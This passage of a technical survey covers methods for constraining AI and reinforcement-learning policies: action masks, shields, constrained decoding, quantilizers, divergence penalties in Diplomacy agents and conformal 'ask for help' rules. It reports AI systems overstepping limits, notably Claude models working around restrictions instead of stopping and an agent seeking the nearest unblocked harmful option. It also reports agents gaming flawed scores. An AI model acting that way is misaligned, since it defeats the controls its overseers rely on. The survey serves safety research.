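They also report that agents trained with ordinary masks fell to −0.9 without the true masks, a much worse result than Huang and Ontañón's. The two tests may not be equivalent, because the −0.9 is listed under predicted masks. A network that never learned to predict validity would supply an arbitrary mask, which could be worse than none.

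Sometimes working out the mask is the expensive part. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, give the example of civil engineering, where checking one change to a design may take extensive simulation. They study an agent that learns the mask by trying actions, with each invalid attempt ending the episode. In the worst case, the expected loss of reward for any method is at least

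(H/4) × min(T, d − 1),

where H is the number of steps in an episode, T the number of episodes and d the number of independent features that determine validity. With 20 steps, 101 features and at least 100 episodes, the loss is at least 500, as much as 25 perfect episodes could earn. Learning a mask by trial is therefore unsuitable where a single invalid action would be a disaster.

### Masks based on human judgement

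A mask can also exclude options that are possible but that an expert considers unwise. Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025) tested this on three business problems in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*. In one, a company could switch off its air conditioning for up to three 15-minute periods a day to keep its peak electricity use below a limit. Policies trained without a mask never succeeded. An untrained policy tends to use up its three chances early in the day, so its training rarely includes a success. A mask that allowed switching off only when the forecast was high raised the success rate to between 34 and 100 per cent, depending on how accurate the forecasts were.

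The same approach made results worse when the expert's rule was poor. In a stock-ordering problem, the masks kept orders close to the size a standard rule advised, or at least that large. The rule works well when running out of stock is expensive. When a lost sale cost four times as much as holding an item, the masks cut costs by 2 to 5 per cent. When the two cost the same, the masks raised costs by 4 to 16 per cent, because they excluded better orders that the unmasked policy found.

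### Shields

An action can be valid now and still make an accident unavoidable later. A shield checks each action against a formal model of what could follow. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), the shield either gives the policy a list of safe actions before it chooses, or checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. Such a list of safe actions is a mask computed from a model, and *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that passes the shield to the learner as a mask.

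Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge. Suppose the car moves as many squares per step as its speed, and the driver can change the speed by at most 1 before each move. If the driver brakes as hard as possible from speed 3, the car moves 2 squares, then 1, then stops, so it needs 3 free squares. With 5 free squares, the shield blocks staying at speed 3, because that move would leave only 2 squares and the car could no longer stop in time.

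The algorithm finds such situations by starting with the states that are already accidents. It then adds every state from which the environment could force an accident whatever the agent did, and repeats this until none are left to add. The shield permits only actions that keep the agent out of this set. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that the computation time grows in proportion to the model's size, but a realistic model may be enormous.

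If a shielded agent starts in a safe state and the model includes everything the environment can do, the agent never has an accident, during training or afterwards, however bad its policy is. The guarantee no longer holds if, for example, the model assumes dry tarmac and the road is icy. Könighofer and colleagues add that a shield can keep a drone out of every state marked as a collision but cannot ensure that the drone's vision system recognises an obstacle.

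Avoiding all risk is often impossible or too restrictive, so some shields allow a small chance of an accident. Könighofer and colleagues tested several risk limits on a simulated delivery drone in gusty wind. The drone learned faster and received higher rewards with shields that allowed a 3 or 5 per cent risk than with no shield or a zero-risk shield, which forced it to take a long detour.

Tolerated risks can add up, however. Suppose the limit on the probability of an accident over four steps is 10 per cent, and each risky action has a 10 per cent chance of causing one. A common kind of shield permits an action if the agent could still meet the limit by acting as safely as possible afterwards. A risky action passes this check at every step, so an agent that takes one all four times has an accident with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent.

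Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield can always keep the risk of an accident within a set limit and also leave every safe policy alone. Their proof uses a case like this. A coin toss sends a robot into one of two rooms, each with a safe lever and a lever that always causes an accident. The permitted risk is 50 per cent. A robot that would pull the bad lever in only one of the rooms meets the limit, but one that would pull it in both is certain to have an accident. The shield observes only the room that the robot entered, so it cannot tell whether the robot would also have pulled the bad lever in the other room. To enforce the limit, it has to block the bad lever in at least one room, which interferes with a robot that would pull it only in that room and was therefore within the limit.

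Heck and colleagues instead use records of earlier runs to build shields that stay within the limit and gradually permit more. This can require a very large number of records. Other recent work tries to do without a model written in advance. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes a shield from a learned model with a margin for error, and proves that the shield is safe with high confidence under stated assumptions. The guarantee in *ProSh* (2025) depends on how accurately a learned critic estimates risk, so it is weakest where the critic has little data. The paper's theory focuses on environments without randomness.

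### Projection and solvers

When an action consists of numbers, a designer can move an invalid proposal to the nearest valid action. This is called projection, and it returns

the a in 𝒜(s) with the smallest distance ‖a − â‖,

where â is the policy's proposal and 𝒜(s) is the set of valid actions. Suppose a shop has room for 100 items and its policy proposes 80 of one product and 60 of another. The nearest order that fits is 60 and 40. Projection makes no use of the products' values, so it returns this order even if the first product earns ten times as much and 80 and 20 would be far better.

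A solver can use a criterion other than distance. In LSFlow, the method of Kong and colleagues, it minimises a learned total cost.

| Method | Guarantee | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Action mask | The policy never selects an excluded action | The mask is correct in the current state |
| Shield with no tolerated risk | The agent never reaches an unsafe state | The model includes everything the environment can do, and the agent starts in a safe state |
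| Shield that enforces a risk limit | The probability of an accident stays within the limit | The probabilities in the model are correct or too cautious |
| Projection or solver | Every action satisfies the written constraints | The constraints are complete, and the solver finds a valid action in time |

None of these methods guarantees that the remaining choice is a good one.

### Constrained text generation

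Software that reads a language model's output often needs an exact format, such as a tool call with the right brackets and field names. Constrained generation masks every token that would make a valid output impossible. Any output the model finishes will have the right format, but the mask can greatly change which valid output the model produces.

Suppose a model starts its answer with A 90 per cent of the time and with B 10 per cent of the time. Without a mask, it goes on to produce a valid output 1 per cent of the time after A and always after B. Valid outputs that start with A therefore have a total probability of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and those that start with B have 0.1, so about 92 per cent of the model's valid outputs start with B. The mask allows both openings, because A can still lead to a valid output. The constrained model therefore still starts with A 90 per cent of the time, and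 the mask then forces it into one of the few valid continuations.

The distortion comes from rescaling the probabilities at each step. If αₜ is the total probability of the permitted tokens at step t, the constrained model produces a valid output with probability

(the model's own probability) / (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ).

*AdapTrack* (2025) uses the same rule to derive the odds between two valid outputs. If the mask removes 99 per cent of the probability in one step after A, every valid output on that path becomes 100 times as likely, while those after B are unchanged. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) measures the distortion at a single step as log(1/α), where α is the share of probability the mask leaves. In the example, this is 0 at the first step, where the mask removes nothing, and 4.6 at the next. A monitor that checks each step would therefore detect the problem only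 after the model has chosen A.

Masking can distort the probabilities of valid outputs even when the model has no strong preferences. In *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), a model gives equal probability to all strings of five binary digits, but a string starting with 0 is valid only if it is all zeros. This leaves 17 valid strings, yet masking produces 00000 half the time instead of one time in 17. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives a milder case with three digits, where one of three valid strings appears half the time.

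Constrained models can also repeat themselves endlessly, since each further repetition is still permitted, as *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes. This happens more often with smaller models. Penalising recent repetition can break the loop but does not correct the distortion.

The simplest correction is to generate whole outputs without a mask and discard the invalid ones. This gives exactly the right distribution, but the example would need about nine attempts on average for one valid output, and a stricter format could need millions. The exact correction without discarding, set out in *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026), multiplies the probability of each token by

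h(text so far plus the token) / h(text so far),

where h is the chance that the model would finish validly from that point. For opening A, this gives 0.9 × 0.01/0.109, or about 8 per cent. Computing h means adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations, which is usually impractical. A 2024 method by Park and colleagues, which the paper on code generation describes, estimates h from earlier samples and so depends on how well those samples cover the valid outputs.

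Two other proposals change the model's probabilities. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* has the model write an unconstrained draft, then condition the constrained answer on it, to make the required format more likely. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the model with the mask in place and rewards complete outputs, which discourages openings that lead to poor results.

Matching the model's own distribution over valid outputs does not always improve the answers. A model may start with A, the right answer, but usually write it in the wrong format. The exact correction would then steer it towards B, a worse answer that it formats correctly more often. Letting the model draft freely first is more promising in that case, because it can work out the answer before it has to follow the format.

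### The nearest unblocked strategy

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* argues that if a system's objective favours a harmful option and its designers forbid that option, the system will tend to choose the most similar option still available. In the page's main example, an agent whose goal is to make people happy plans to give them heroin. When its programmers penalise that, it turns to cocaine. When they penalise every known drug, it starts looking for a new one, and when they forbid it to administer drugs at all, it plans to pay humans to do so.

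The city that compares ambulance rosters by response time alone could have the same problem. If it forbids rosters without rest breaks, the fastest remaining roster may give each crew a one-minute break. If it requires a 20-minute break, the fastest may put it at the start of the shift, before anyone is tired. As with edge instantiation, each new rule excludes some bad rosters, but the score still omits the crews' exhaustion.

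Arbital supports the argument by noting that when a government outlaws a profitable practice, companies often adopt a similar one that is barely legal. Claude models also worked around a restriction instead of stopping in most of the cases described in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026).

The argument applies only when the objective is wrong and the set of remaining options is rich. If the objective is right, the policy's next-best option is the one people want. When an ambulance breaks down, for example, a dispatcher wants the policy to pick the closest substitute. Most masks in games are of this kind, since they exclude impossible moves that the designers have no reason to fear. If few options remain, people can check them all. Arbital gives the example of noughts and crosses, where anyone can confirm that no other square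 is equivalent to the centre. Chess has far too many positions to check, but its rules define winning exactly, so designers don't have to keep correcting a chess program.

A commenter on the page, Paul, accepts most of the reasoning but doubts that anyone sensible would build the system it describes. He sees it as a reason not to build systems that maximise an explicit objective with penalties added for bad solutions. The reply is that advanced systems will probably end up maximising something over a rich set of options, whatever their designers intended. That disagreement is about future designs, but a developer can test the concern on an existing policy by forbidding the harmful option it chooses most often and looking at what it chooses next.

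### Forbidden lists and permitted lists

Arbital concludes that designers should list what a system may do instead of what it may not. The difference matters most when the set of options is large or growing. Suppose a company gives its agent a library of 7,471 tools. If the company forbids 50 of them, the agent can use the other 7,421 and any tool added later. If it permits only 50, the agent can't use a new tool until someone approves it. Omitting a harmful option from a forbidden list leaves it available, while omitting a useful one from a permitted list usually only reduces performance.

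Excluding good options can do serious harm. A dispatcher limited to approved vehicles could not send the new paramedic motorcycle, even when it was the only vehicle that could reach a patient in time. Stappert and colleagues' stock masks also excluded the best orders, which were outside the permitted range.

A list of permitted tools can also allow more than it seems to. Two tools that are harmless on their own can do damage together, for example if one reads private files and the other sends messages, and fifty tools make 2,500 ordered pairs. Even a list with a single tool barely restricts the agent if that tool runs any command the agent writes.

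## Keeping choices close to trusted behaviour

A designer who cannot list every bad option may still have good records of how competent people choose. Limiting how far a policy departs from those choices restrains it even on options that nobody thought to forbid. The designer describes the trusted behaviour with a base distribution, which gives each action a probability b(a). For example, b(a) could be the share of experienced dispatchers who would choose action a in a given situation.

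### Quantilizers

A quantilizer ranks actions by score and draws one at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the idea, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises.

In the BCQ example, dispatchers sent ambulance A 60 per cent of the time, B 30, C 9 and D 1. Suppose the policy's scores rank D first, then C, B and A. With q = 10 per cent, the top fraction consists of D and C, whose base probabilities add up to 10 per cent. Dividing each by q gives D a 10 per cent chance and C a 90 per cent chance. With q = 20 per cent, the top fraction also includes a third of B's base probability, so D has a 5 per cent chance, C 45 and B 50. Setting q to 100 per cent gives plain imitation, and any q of 1 per cent or less gives D every time. BCQ ruled out C and D altogether, whereas a quantilizer can choose a rare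 action but limits how often it does so.

The limit follows from the division by q. If c(a) is the harm that action a causes, and harm is never negative, then

π(a) ≤ b(a)/q for every action a, and therefore

Σ π(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ b(a) c(a).

The expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base, whatever the harm is, so the designer doesn't need to know c. If people choose a harmful action once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 1 per cent chooses it at most once in 10,000 decisions on average. It reaches that limit only if the action scores in the top 1 per cent. But an agent that makes a million tool calls a day could still take the action 100 times daily.

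No other rule with this guarantee has a higher average score. The harm might come from any single action, so a rule that satisfies the bound for every possible kind of harm can never choose an action a with probability greater than b(a)/q. The quantilizer chooses the highest-scoring actions with exactly that probability.

To apply q = 1 per cent in practice, a system can draw 1,000 actions from the base, score them and pick one of the top ten at random, which keeps the same cap. Best-of-n sampling also has a cap, because it can choose an action only if that action is among the n draws, and the probability of that is at most n × b(a). The best of 100 draws therefore has the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 1 per cent, although its choice ranks slightly lower on average.

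A simpler way to avoid extreme choices is to accept any action that scores well enough. However, MIRI points out that building a second system that maximises the score might itself score well enough. A quantilizer would rarely build such a system if that action is rare in its base distribution.

### Where the base comes from

MIRI suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them. A designer can train a model to imitate recorded decisions, and *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model as a natural way to build a quantilizer. The bound on the probability of a harmful action then depends on the model's probabilities rather than those of the people it imitates. If a small imitation error raises the model's probability of that action from one in a million to one in a thousand, the bound at q = 1 per cent rises from one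 in 10,000 to one in ten. Confirming a probability as small as one in a million would take millions of random draws.

The base can also make good actions too rare. In the board game *Diplomacy*, players give orders to all their units at once. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) shows a position in which exactly two of Austria's possible actions would dislodge a crucial French unit. Random sampling finds one of them about once in a million tries, so a quantilizer with a uniform base and q = 1 per cent would play one of them at most once in 10,000 turns. To let it play one of them every time, the designer would have to lower q to one in a million, but then a harmful action with the same base probability could also become certain. The cap is the same for all equally rare actions, so the base has to make good actions more common than bad ones.

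Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee. Suppose an agent can do serious harm only by taking five particular steps in a row, each with a base probability of 1 in 100. The base probability of all five is about one in ten billion. If the agent quantilizes each step separately with q = 1 per cent, the probability of each step can rise to 1, and so can the probability of the whole sequence. Quantilizing complete five-step plans would keep the probability to at most one in 100 million, but the agent would then have to score whole plans. If decisions are unrelated and their harms add up, the original factor of 1/q still applies to the total.

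The proof also covers only harm, not the benefits that may offset it. Suppose that ordinary actions have large side effects that the score omits, half of them worth +10 and half −10. Imitation gets an average of 0, but a quantilizer with q = 50 per cent might keep only the harmful half and get −10. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that if the omitted part of an action's value is never positive and averages at least −k under the base, a quantilizer's true value is at least its average score minus k/q. If the omitted part has no limit in either direction, only imitation has a guarantee.

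Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. A hopping robot scored points for leaning forward and a car for being far to the right. A pinball player was scored on its game points, although the designer did not want it to trap the ball between two bumpers. Agents trained to maximise these scores exploited the flaw in all three tasks and did worse than the quantilizers. A quantilizer with q = 1 per cent did much better than plain imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation with the car and at pinball, the only one of the three tasks for which the theory gives a guarantee. A shortage of data may explain the weaker results, because the quantilizers were networks trained to copy the highest-scoring demonstrations, and the top 1 per cent of 380 recorded pinball games is about four games.

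### A penalty on divergence

A designer can instead subtract a penalty from the policy's expected score that grows as the policy moves away from the base. The policy then maximises

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ × KL(π ‖ b),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and KL is the divergence used earlier for best-of-n sampling. The solution is

π*(a) = b(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective, which becomes λ log Z − λ × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is zero only when π equals π*. A large λ gives nearly the base distribution, and a small λ gives nearly the highest-scoring action.

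The penalty limits the average departure from trusted behaviour, while a quantilizer limits how much more likely each action can become. Suppose the scores of A, B, C and D in the dispatch example are −10, −9, −8 and −5, and λ is 1. The formula gives D a 42 per cent chance, although dispatchers chose it only 1 per cent of the time. If an error raises D's score to −1, its chance rises to 97 per cent. The quantilizer with q = 10 per cent gives D a 10 per cent chance in both cases, because it uses only the ranking of the scores.

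The same difference matters for the harmful action with a base probability of one in a million. A policy can raise that probability to 1 in 100 with a divergence of only 0.08. A quantilizer with q = 1 per cent has a much larger divergence, 4.6, but its probability of taking the harmful action is at most 1 in 10,000. Another policy with a divergence of 4.6 could take it 38 per cent of the time. When errors in the score are heavy-tailed, optimising the score can make rare actions much more likely while the divergence stays small.

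If all scores lie within a range R, the penalty caps each action's probability at exp(R/λ) times its base probability. A λ of about 0.22R matches the quantilizer's factor of 100. With λ = 0.1R the factor is about 22,000, and with λ = 0.01R the cap has no practical effect. The penalty's advantage is that a rare action can become common if its score is far above the rest, which is useful when the score is right.

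### Human-like play in *Diplomacy*

The board game *Diplomacy* is the main experimental test of keeping a policy close to human play in a very large action space. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres. Each turn they secretly order every unit to hold, move, support another unit or help another cross water. A player can have up to 17 units with about 26 valid orders each, which gives roughly 10²⁴ joint orders. A support order must match the supported move exactly, so allies need matching expectations about each other's orders, even in the "no-press" version, where players cannot talk. Seven equally good players would each score 14.3 per cent on average.

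In 2021 Meta trained an agent called DORA without any human games. A network proposes candidate orders, and a search looks for an approximate equilibrium among them, meaning a set of strategies where no player would gain by being the only one to switch. DORA also finds orders that the network would never propose, by taking a good set of orders and changing those of the units around one place on the map. It could cope with the number of options in a two-player version of the game, where it averaged 78 per cent against top human players after a correction to reduce the effect of chance.

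DORA did badly in seven-player games. A single DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an agent built on human games, scored 11.0 per cent. A single SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1 per cent. Two separately trained versions of DORA also did poorly when they played together, scoring 7.5 and 3.2 per cent. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that each training run had probably settled on its own conventions, which did not suit other players.

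*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) added the divergence penalty to the search. Its method, piKL, uses a network trained to imitate humans to select up to 30 of the most likely orders for each player. It then looks for an equilibrium in which each player is penalised for departing from that network's policy. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as well as the imitation network did, and its score was 1.4 times as high. With λ = 0.001, it scored higher and predicted humans better than search without a penalty. In chess and Go, search guided by a human-imitation network also predicted human moves slightly better than the network alone. For strong amateur chess players, accuracy rose from 53.2 to 54.3 per cent.

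The penalty accounted for only part of this success. In a pool of eight *Diplomacy* agents, piKL with λ = 0.001 scored 32.9 per cent, compared with 31.3 per cent for a similar search without the penalty and 7.9 per cent for pure imitation. That search also considered only orders to which the imitation network gave a high probability, so it stayed fairly close to human play even without the penalty.

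A later agent, Diplodocus, also used the penalty during self-play. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) drew a separate λ for each simulated player, so that training included both human-like players and players that could depart further from human play. After the first turn, Diplodocus chose its orders with λ = 0.0001 while modelling the other players as staying closer to human play. The researchers entered four agents in a tournament with 62 people, and each agent played 50 games against six humans.

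| Agent | Use of human play in training | Average score | Rank among 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty for all players, stronger settings | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Penalty for all players, some of it very weak | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | Opponents imitate humans, no penalty on its own play | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The ranking includes everyone who played at least five games. The error margins are too wide to show that Diplodocus beats the best humans, or even BRBot. BRBot's result suggests that much of the benefit came from predicting what humans would do rather than from restraining the agent's own choices. In a separate test among computer agents, an agent that started from human data but was trained without a penalty scored 15 per cent, while the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28 and 29 per cent.

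These results are good evidence that a human base helps an agent cooperate with people, but weak evidence that the penalty would prevent harm. Scores in *Diplomacy* run from 0 to 1, so a λ of 0.0001 allows almost any change in an order's probability.

Cicero, which Meta tested in 2022, also negotiated with the other players in writing. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, gave it a base that depends on the conversation, so a promise of support makes the matching orders more likely. Cicero then played the action with the highest value of

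Q(a) + λ log b(a), with λ = 0.003.

To be chosen, an order that people give a thousandth as often as another must therefore have a predicted share of the score about 2 percentage points higher. Over 40 games in an online league, Cicero averaged 25.8 per cent and its human opponents 12.4 per cent. But this rule always takes the top action, so it doesn't cap how much more often than people Cicero can choose an action. If an action with a base probability of one in a million is really worth the same as a common alternative, Cicero will choose it every time once it is overvalued by about 4 percentage points more than the alternative. Carey proves that rules like this, which pick the action with the highest sum of score and likeness to humans, can have unlimited losses when the actions form a continuum.

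Language model developers also use the penalty when training on human preferences. The base is then usually an earlier version of the model, so the penalty can also preserve that version's faults.

### Asking for help

A policy can also stay close to trusted behaviour by handing uncertain decisions to a person. It needs a rule for when to do this, because a policy that never acted would avoid every mistake but, as *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes, would be of no practical use.

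*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. It uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask for help. Suppose a robot is told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. A language model writes four possible next steps, KnowNo adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", and the model gives each a probability. The robot keeps every option whose probability passes a threshold. It acts if only one option remains and asks a person to choose if there are several.

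The threshold comes from test scenarios with known answers. Suppose there are 99 of them and the designer will accept a 10 per cent failure rate. For each scenario, KnowNo records the model's error as 1 minus the probability it assigned to the right option, then takes the 90th smallest of these numbers. If that is 0.85, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.15. With 0.55 for the plastic bowl and 0.35 for the metal one, it would keep both and ask for help.

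The guarantee assumes that the new scenario comes from the same distribution as the 99 old ones. Its number is then equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the combined order, so at least 90 per cent of the time it is among the 90 lowest and the set contains the right option. If people always answer correctly, the robot completes at least 90 per cent of its tasks. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, though poor probabilities lead to larger sets and more questions. Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo needed 10 to 24 per cent less human help than the methods they compared it with. For tasks with several steps, they calibrate on whole sequences, using the lowest probability the model assigns to the right option at any step.

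The 90 per cent is an average over scenarios, so a robot could fail in every kitchen with a metal bowl and still meet the guarantee if such kitchens make up less than 10 per cent of the total.

The sets grow as the list of options gets longer. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around 3 for the right option and around 0 for wrong ones. A threshold of 1.36 keeps the right option 95 per cent of the time, but each wrong option has a 9 per cent chance of passing.

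| Options | Average number of wrong options in the set |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.35 |
| 160 | 14 |
| 7,471 | about 650 |

The policy can act alone about two times in three when there are five options, but with 160 it would almost always hand the choice to a person, who would have to read about 15 suggestions. KnowNo avoids this by having the model write only four candidates. If the right step is not among them, the right answer is "not listed", and a person has to supply the step.

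The problem is worse when a decision combines several choices. For the six emergency calls with 25 ambulances, a separate set for each call must contain the right ambulance about 99.2 per cent of the time to ensure that all six do so 95 per cent of the time. With the same distributions of scores, each set then holds about 7.5 ambulances, which gives roughly 180,000 combinations, including those that use an ambulance more than once. A person could still choose an ambulance for one call at a time, but only if the right choice for one call doesn't depend on the others.

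### When the policy doesn't know it should ask

The guarantee fails under distribution shift. Suppose a fifth of a robot's new tasks involve an unfamiliar appliance, and in half of those the model gives a wrong step such a high probability that the set contains only that step, and the robot acts without asking. If the robot still fails at 10 per cent of familiar tasks, its overall failure rate is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 18 per cent.

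Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* summarises experiments from 2026 that show how hard such cases are to detect. In the video game *CoinRun*, an agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent hand control to an expert and compared rules for when it should do so. Asking the expert when the agent's top action had a low probability worked about as well as any other rule, and so did asking at random at each step. More sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar situations did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level whether to ask. Asking at random at each step works because an agent that is still playing after a long time has probably missed the coin. This rule would not help if reaching the wrong goal did immediate damage.

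Language models' probabilities give some information about their uncertainty. In tests of 15 models on multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that chat models assigned to their answers did not match how often those answers were right, and more capable models were no better calibrated. But answers with higher probabilities were more often right, and this relationship was stronger in more capable models. Conformal prediction can correct the mismatch because it sets its threshold using questions with known answers. Its sets of possible answers stay small only if more probable answers are more often right.

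Telling an agent that it may stop can also help. In a 2025 study, Plaut and colleagues gave 12 language models 144 simulated tool-use tasks, and another language model scored their safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. One prompt told the agent to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences or lacked the information to act safely. With this prompt, average safety rose by 0.40 and average helpfulness fell by 0.03. A prompt that only mentioned the option of quitting raised safety by 0.17. The study did not test a prompt that urged caution without mentioning quitting, so the gain may come partly from the general warning.

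Theoretical results give stronger guarantees but require stronger assumptions. Plaut and colleagues proved in 2025 that an agent can ask a mentor for help with a shrinking share of its decisions while its average reward approaches the mentor's, even if some mistakes are permanent. A 2026 theorem covers agents that have no mentor but can fall back on a safe action with zero reward. Such an agent always takes the safe action in situations far from its training. In closer situations, it acts unless it has enough evidence that the reward there is negative, so it gradually narrows down where it should act. Both proofs assume that the agent can measure exactly how far a situation is from familiar ones. The second also assumes that the reward for acting changes gradually with that distance. These assumptions are demanding. In *CoinRun*, moving one small yellow object changed very little on the screen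 but made the agent's usual behaviour wrong.
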